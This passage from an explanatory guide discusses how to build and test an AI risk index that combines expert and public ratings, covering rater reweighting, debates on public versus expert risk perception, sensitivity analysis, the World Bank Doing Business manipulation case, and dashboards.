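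Kieslich and colleagues also found that respondents who thought AI systems were generally fair, unbiased and trustworthy were more likely to say that the benefits outweighed the risks. Each extra point on the five-point fairness scale was associated with about 0.3 points more acceptance of the risk. Knowledge of AI, use of AI and trust in the German courts had no clear effect. All the tested factors together explained only 11% of the variation in acceptance, and respondents rated their own knowledge, which is a rough measure. Still, these results give little reason to expect that teaching people about AI would change their minds about AI judges.

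The respondents' average acceptance was almost the same for the two uses, at 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation on a scale from 1 to 5, although the EU's AI Act treats them very differently and classes mediation as high-risk. The averages may also hide disagreement, since some respondents wanted no machines in court at all and others hoped that AI would be more neutral than a judge. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) argues that most surveys on attitudes to AI have this problem, because averages for a whole population can hide groups with quite different patterns of concern. If a quarter of lay raters give a harm a 10 and the rest agree with the experts, compilers should find out who is in that quarter rather than conclude that the public as a whole disagrees with the experts.

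### Exposure, trust and interests

Some lay raters may face the harm themselves. For job loss, compilers can compare lay raters whose work AI could soon do with those in safer jobs. If the first group rates job loss 9.2 and the second 7.8, exposure probably explains part of the gap. Asking everyone to rate the harm both to themselves and to the country would help show whether people in threatened jobs give higher ratings because they are worried about themselves or because they know more about what AI can do.

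Testing whether trust explains the gap requires an experiment, because people who distrust AI companies may also differ from others in many other ways. Compilers could ask a random half of each group to assume that an independent body inspects every system before release. If this lowers the public's ratings by a full point and hardly changes the experts', much of the gap comes from doubts about who is in charge, which experts may not share. A public information campaign would be the wrong response to such a gap, because it wouldn't provide independent inspection.

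Experts can also have a stake in the answer. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public. Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without consent, versus 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin see a possible conflict of interest, because practitioners who can build products faster may earn more and advance sooner. They also suggest that practitioners know how slow and expensive it is to get permission from rights holders, which would be a difference in information.

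Comparing industry staff with academics could help to separate these explanations, but the study combines the two. It would have been a weak test anyway. About a third of the practitioners worked in industry before Loakman and Lin removed people who reported too little knowledge of AI. If that share stayed the same, about 25 industry staff remained, and a figure of 31% for a group that size has a margin of error of 18 points. The 27-point gap is too large to be chance, but its exact size is unreliable because the volunteers came from university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of the public sample worked in technology.

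Among the practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. Career interests evidently don't stop many people in the field from criticising it, but they may have more influence on questions where a particular answer would make the respondent's own work harder, as with copyright.

Even a clear difference between industry and independent experts wouldn't show which group is biased. For example, company staff may have seen safeguards that outsiders haven't. Compilers should therefore ask each group for its reasons.

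### Matching the groups by age and sex

Suppose 80% of the experts are men, and the men rate job loss 4.7 on average while the women rate it 6.2. The panel's average is then 5.0, compared with 8.5 for the public. If compilers reweight the panel to be half women, its average rises to 5.45 and the gap with the public shrinks from 3.5 to 3.05. The sex ratio accounts for about an eighth of the gap in this example. It also accounts for a modest share of the gap in the Pew Research Center survey.

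Reweighting makes the expert average less precise. In a panel of 80 men and 20 women, each woman would count as 2.5 people and each man as 0.625, so the panel would be only as precise as an evenly balanced panel of 64. Matching by age as well may be impossible, because a panel might include no women over 65. It is often easier to pick out the lay raters who resemble the experts instead. A survey of 2,000 adults will include plenty of male graduates in their thirties and forties. If they rate job loss 8.3, close to the public's 8.5, then age, sex and education explain very little of the gap.

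### Should public fears set priorities?

Once compilers know why expert and public ratings differ, they still have to decide whether the public's rating should affect the index. Legal scholars and psychologists have argued about a similar question for decades.

Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm and the politicians who respond to it lead governments to spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants set priorities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people with little time or information rely on mental shortcuts, and may judge an event likely because they can easily remember one. He would give more power to expert agencies that are shielded from politics and weigh costs against benefits.

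This position fits gaps in likelihood ratings that close when people learn the facts. If the informed half of the sample rates cyberattacks as experts do, the uninformed rating was a mistake by the raters' own standards, and using it would not serve their interests. The position fits much less well where experts have no record of accurate forecasts. It also doesn't fit gaps in severity ratings, because someone has to decide what counts as a cost in a cost-benefit analysis.

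Paul Slovic found that lay people's idea of "risk" covers more than yearly deaths. If this explains the gap between the two groups, the gap should remain after the briefing and shrink when compilers ask separately about the other considerations, such as the potential for catastrophe. The German respondents who wanted a human judge fit Slovic's description well, and so do some experts. In the MIT Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked much higher among the experts' concerns than on the severity scale, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may have missed some of what concerned them.

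A high public rating may mean that people have noticed something the experts missed, but some raters have just misread a headline. Compilers who want to defend a rating on Slovic's grounds should be able to name the missing consideration and show that raters care about it.

The law professor Dan Kahan traces disagreements about risk to people's cultural values. His *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* contrasts three accounts of how people judge danger. In the first, people weigh costs and benefits sensibly, and fear or relief follows from the result. In the second, which he attributes to Sunstein, emotion replaces careful thought and distorts judgment. In the third, which Kahan prefers, people consider what accepting or forbidding a risk would imply about their society, and emotion helps them see which choice fits their values. In debates over gun control, for example, people's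 views on the danger of guns often match their views on what guns stand for.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that such values explain differences among experts as well as among the public. If so, leaving decisions to experts replaces one set of values with another. In a follow-up, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views as failures of reasoning. Slovic co-wrote both papers, which shows that his position and Kahan's are compatible, though they emphasise different things.

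In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that culture influences people's beliefs because their ability to reason is limited. Most people can't check the evidence on nuclear power themselves, so they adopt the beliefs of those around them. On this view, a mistaken belief is still mistaken even if culture explains why people hold it.

The dispute led Kahan and his co-authors to run an experiment, according to his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2016). They gave people a small table of figures and asked what it showed. When the figures concerned a skin cream, people who were better with numbers gave the right answer more often. When the same kind of table concerned gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped much more if the right answer suited the person's politics. This counts against the idea that more careful thinking would remove cultural disagreement. However, the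 participants were members of the public, so the experiment can't show that specialists reason this way about their own subject.

Kahan's account fits when ratings vary with worldview within both groups. Suppose raters with one worldview give a harm a 7 on average and those with another give it a 4, whether or not they are experts. A public sample split evenly between them averages 5.5, while a panel with 80% of its members from the more worried side averages 6.4, so the groups differ by 0.9 even though expertise has no effect on the ratings. Compilers can check for this by asking both groups a few questions about their values, such as how far government should limit what individuals and businesses do. In the German study, political position was only slightly associated with accepting AI legal advice and not associated with accepting AI mediation, so culture may matter less for AI than it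 does for guns. But left and right are a crude measure of worldview, and AI could still become a partisan issue.

Sunstein seems right about likelihood, because how often a harm happens doesn't depend on people's values. Kahan and Slovic have the better case on severity, because how much a harm matters is often not a factual question, and the public's values should count in judging it. An index can reflect both points if people rate likelihood and severity separately. Sunstein's disagreement with Kahan and Slovic remains hard to settle for harms such as the loss of control over advanced AI, where the experts' own estimates of likelihood may depend partly on their outlook.

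### When experts are the worried ones

Experts sometimes rate a risk higher than the public does, though much of this debate concerns a public that fears too much. In the four-harm example, the largest gap after subtracting 1.75 is for cyberattacks, which the experts rate higher. Real cases include global warming in the 1980s and, by a small margin, inaccurate information from AI. Sunstein's term "misfearing" also includes neglecting serious risks.

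People may rate a harm lower than experts do because they don't see it happen. A bank that stops an AI-assisted attack has little reason to announce it, while anyone who uses a chatbot sees it make mistakes. The best test is to give half of the lay raters the facts. If their ratings rise to the experts' level, the regulator has a good reason to warn the public and to act before the public demands it.

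Experts can also rate a harm too highly. Security specialists deal with successful attacks every day, and some of them sell protection against such attacks. Compilers can ask experts from other fields to rate cyberattacks after reading the same evidence. If those ratings are closer to the public's 7.0 than to the specialists' 8.0, the specialists' rating may partly reflect their line of work.

Both groups may also have the facts right and still disagree. Many people know that criminals steal card details but expect their bank to refund the money, so they reasonably consider the theft a nuisance. A specialist who adds up the banks' losses sees billions of dollars. If this is the reason for the disagreement, the half of the sample given the facts would still rate cyberattacks low, and the compilers would learn more by asking who ends up paying than by sending out another fact sheet.

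## Testing the ranking and publishing it

By this stage, compilers have chosen a list of harms, two groups of raters, a scale, a weight and a formula, and other competent people might have made any of these choices differently. A sensitivity analysis recomputes the index under other defensible choices to see which results change. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed using such tests while an index is still being built, so that the results can influence its design.

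### Running the test on the four harms

1. List the defensible options for each choice before seeing any results. For the four-harm example, suppose these are raw ratings or z-scores, and any expert weight from 30% to 70%.
2. Pick one option for each choice at random.
3. Resample the raters. If the panel has 100 experts, draw 100 names from it at random, putting each name back before the next draw. Some experts then count twice and others not at all, which imitates the luck of who took part. Do the same for the public.
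4. Compute the index and note each harm's rank.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range of ranks for each harm.

When experts and the public are weighted equally, the top risk is cyberattacks if the index uses raw ratings and job loss if it uses z-scores. Cyberattacks rank first once the experts' weight exceeds one third with raw ratings, or about 0.56 with z-scores. Few readers would guess that the choice between raw ratings and z-scores can change the top risk, so the compilers should say so beside the ranking.

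The next table leaves out the resampling and shows how often each harm takes each rank.

| Harm | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 64% | 17% | 19% | 0% | 1–3 |
| Job loss | 36% | 17% | 47% | 0% | 1–3 |
| False information | 0% | 66% | 34% | 0% | 2–3 |
| Discrimination | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 |

The 64% depends on which options the compilers listed, so it is not the probability that cyberattacks are the worst of the four harms. If they add min-max scaling as a third option, the figure drops to 55%, even though min-max scores rank these harms almost exactly as z-scores do. The range of ranks is safer to report because near-duplicate options don't change it much.

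Suppose 100 experts and 400 members of the public rate the harms, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.1. If the two groups have equal weight, resampling almost never changes the top-ranked harm when the index uses raw ratings, and changes it in only about 2% of runs when the index uses z-scores. An ordinary margin of error would therefore make the top rank look secure.

Other indexes have much noisier ratings. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient, includes a test with repeated scoring. The Netherlands scored from 30.4 to 50.3, and the United Kingdom from 42.5 to 50.4, so a single round could have put the Netherlands 20 points behind the United Kingdom or almost 8 points ahead of it.

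Compilers can also work out which choice matters most by scoring each run 1 if cyberattacks lead and 0 if they don't, then calculating how much the variance of those scores would fall, on average, if one choice were fixed. Paruolo and colleagues measure a component's influence in the same way. Fixing the weight would remove about 40% of the variance and fixing the normalisation about 34%. The rest comes from the interaction between the two, since the normalisation only matters when the weight is between 0.33 and 0.56. A committee that debates the weight at length but leaves the normalisation to a statistician is therefore skipping a choice that affects the result almost as much.

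Part of the ranking can also be checked without a computer. If both groups rate one harm above another, no weighted average of their ratings can reverse that order, with raw ratings or with z-scores. The four harms form six pairs. Both groups rate discrimination below each of the other three harms, so the order within those three pairs is fixed. The groups disagree about the remaining three pairs, so their order depends on the method.

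### Tests that are too easy to pass

A sensitivity analysis can show that a ranking is robust only to the alternatives it tests. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which covers the opportunities and disruption that AI may bring to industries, tests its ranking of five industries with 10,000 random sets of weights, all within five percentage points of the original. The industries moved by 0.19 places on average, and the paper calls the ranking robust.

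For the four harms, that test would vary the experts' weight from 45% to 55%. Job loss ranks first throughout that range when the index uses z-scores, but cyberattacks do when it uses raw ratings. A team using z-scores and a team using raw ratings could therefore each report that its top risk passed the test, even though they named different risks.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI. It gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 30% to conditions such as the rule of law and 10% to the work of civil society. The report describes an audit that produced 47 alternative rankings, using seven ways of normalising the data, three sets of weights, two kinds of average and five methods based on ranks or pairwise comparisons.

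The published ranges use only the 15 rankings closest to the index's own method, and they drop the highest and lowest result for each country. Norway ranks first in all 13 remaining results. China is 42nd with a range of 40 to 72, and South Africa is 77th with a range of 48 to 79. Across the 15 rankings, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places.

Adeleke and colleagues had a fair reason to leave out the geometric averages, which changed the ranking most. These averages penalise zeros heavily, and many countries have no AI policy yet in some areas. Dropping each country's extreme results is harder to defend, because they had already accepted all 15 methods as plausible and a cautious reader wants to see the extremes. Still, they disclose what they left out, and anyone can recalculate the scores from the data and code they released.

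Many compilers instead report the correlation between their ranking and an alternative one. For example, *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compared 16 other methods with the simple average for ten fictitious countries, and 13 of them had correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 with it. Such figures can mislead readers who care mainly about the top of the list. If standardising reorders the top three of forty harms as it did in the example, and leaves the rest unchanged, the rank correlation is above 0.999 even though a different harm comes first.

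The World Bank rates the policies of poor countries and uses the ratings to allocate cheap loans, with extra weight on governance. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2012) calculated that the weighted ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with equally weighted ones. Yet switching from equal weights to the Bank's changed the implied allocation by at least 20% for 31 of 77 countries.

### Checking the ratings against events

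A ranking can survive every recalculation and still be wrong, since all the runs use the same ratings. Testing the ratings themselves requires outcomes.

Resolved forecasts are the best source of evidence. If the items have dates and thresholds, some will resolve within a year or two, and compilers can check whether harms that experts rated 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time. But even if experts are exactly right to give ten unrelated harms a 20% chance each, there is an 11% chance that none happens and a 12% chance that four or more do. One edition's results can therefore expose only large errors.

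Incident records are useful for harms that happen often, such as fraud, but not for rare ones. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% a year when it is really 10%. A year without the catastrophe has a probability of 98% under the first figure and 90% under the second, so compilers can learn almost nothing from it about which is right. Even ten years without the catastrophe would favour the wrong figure by only a little over two to one.

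Diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, are also a problem because they have no date, place or victim for a database to record. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* leaves out job loss, so if compilers adjusted their index until it matched the tracker, job loss would fall to the bottom however many people lost their jobs.

Counts also depend on who reports. A law that requires companies to disclose AI incidents could double the recorded number in a year when the true number fell. Since raters read the news, a close match between their ratings and a database built from news reports may show only that both reflect news coverage.

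Forecasts can also fail because people acted on them. If a high rating for voice-cloning fraud leads banks to tighten their checks, losses may fall and the experts will seem to have overstated the risk. This is another reason to state in each item which safeguards raters should assume. Compilers can then set aside the forecasts whose assumptions didn't hold.

No event can prove raters right about which kind of loss is worse. Compilers can test only whether these judgments are stable, by asking the same people again a few weeks later and checking whether a second sample of raters ranks the losses in the same order.

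### How a ranking moved seven places

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies on their business regulations, and governments watched the ranking closely. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in two editions. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how China's rank changed in the days before publication.

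China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and Chinese officials had complained that this understated their reforms. In October 2017 one of the team's leaders approved a final report for printing that ranked China 85th. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. The chief executive ruled this out for political reasons. The team then considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of a weighted average, but that would have raised other countries too.

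In the end, a small group looked for data points that were reasonably open to question and that they could change without affecting other countries. They changed three, which raised China's score by less than one point but moved the country up seven places, back to 78th. The chief executive denied asking the adviser who guided these changes to get involved, but the investigators found the staff's account more credible.

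Each change was defensible on its own. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans that experts disagreed about. The changes were improper because the team went looking for them after it had seen the rank and knew which rank its managers wanted.

The 2020 edition had similar problems. The team's manager brought in a new method weeks before publication after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff told the investigators that this broke the Bank's policy, but none of them could produce a written rule against it. The Bank also sold advice to some of the governments it ranked, including Saudi Arabia's. The team altered Saudi Arabia's data to move it past Jordan on the list of most improved countries. The World Bank (2021) ended the report in September 2021.

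An AI risk index could come under the same pressure from a company whose product causes a highly ranked harm, or from a ministry that pays for the survey. It would also be easier to manipulate. In the four-harm example, a manager could put job loss at the top by asking for z-scores, without changing any ratings.

Compilers can protect themselves by writing down the method and giving the scoring code to an outsider before the ratings arrive. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, independent audits, and keeping the rankings inside the team until the report is final. They also advised the World Bank to protect staff who object, because many had feared losing their jobs. Compilers shouldn't sell advice on how to improve a score.

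### What to publish

For job loss, the entry in a published index might look like this, with raw ratings and equal weights.

| | Job loss |
|---|---|
| Expert rating | 5.0 |
| Public rating | 8.5 |
| Expert-public gap | +3.5 |
| Combined score | 6.75 |
| Rank | 3rd of 4 |
| Range of ranks | 1st to 3rd |
| What would put it first | z-scores, or an expert weight below one third |

Readers need to know how the items were worded, how each group was recruited, when it answered, why it has its weight, and who paid for the index. The compilers should also release the individual answers and the scoring code. But if only 34 experts rated a harm, their country and type of employer may reveal who gave which answer, so it is better to publish those details in broad categories or as separate totals.

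From the second edition on, an index needs a log of changes to its method. Suppose the score for job loss rises from 6.75 to 7.42. The experts' rating rose from 5.0 to 5.5 and the public's from 8.5 to 8.7, but the compilers also cut the experts' weight from 50% to 40%. With the old weights, the new score would be 7.10, so 0.35 points of the rise come from the ratings and 0.32 from the new weights. Without the log, a journalist would report the whole 0.67 as growing alarm. Outsiders can't separate the effects of new ratings and new weights in IMD's clock.

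The remaining 0.35 could reflect events or a change of mood, since public opinion on AI can shift a lot within a year. Compilers can get some idea of which by asking raters in every edition to judge the same few described accidents. If those ratings rise as much as the rating for job loss, people have become harsher judges in general. If only the job loss rating has risen, compilers should look at what happened to employment between the two surveys. Asking some of the previous raters the same questions also helps, since a new sample can differ from the old one even if nobody has changed their mind.

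### The case for a dashboard

Some critics would publish the separate ratings without combining them. Ravallion distinguishes two kinds of composite. Gross domestic product adds up very different goods, but economic theory gives a reason to weight them by market price. In what he calls a "mashup index", neither theory nor established practice determines the ingredients or the weights, so its producers can set them as they like. Any index that combines expert and public ratings of AI harms is a mashup index, because no market or theory determines how many points of public worry equal one point of expert worry.

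Ravallion suggests a dashboard instead, which shows the components side by side without a total. The components are often more useful than a total to someone who has to act. A regulator who learns that experts rate cyberattacks 8.0 can ask them which systems are exposed, and one who learns that the public rates job loss 8.5 can find out whose jobs are at risk.

A single rank also encourages people to raise the rank rather than improve what it measures. Ravallion recalls a cabinet minister whose president had told him to do something quickly about the country's low ranking in *Doing Business*. The minister picked the key indicators, changed a few laws and raised the ranking markedly. He readily admitted that this was unlikely to do much for the country's development.

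The usual reply is that readers will form a total even if the compilers don't print one. Most people who see two columns of ratings will add them up. That gives 15 for cyberattacks, 14 for false information and 13.5 for job loss, the same totals as the raw, equally weighted index, but without anyone having deliberately chosen or tested that method. With a longer dashboard, people may count the red cells, so a concern that appears in three columns counts three times. Ravallion himself mainly asks for clearer warnings and closer scrutiny, and doesn't want to abolish composite indexes.

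The reply justifies publishing a total, but not an exact ranking that the data can't support. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* recommends the simplest transparent method if rankings are stable. If they are unstable, it advises developers to ask whether a single composite is justified, and to report the dashboard alongside the composite.

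The four harms fall into the sensitive group. The index's compilers could publish both the expert and the public ratings, and list cyberattacks, false information and job loss alphabetically in an upper tier, with discrimination below. A regulator who could fund only one new team would still have to choose among the top three, but would know that the choice depends on how to weigh expert against public ratings and how to read the scale.
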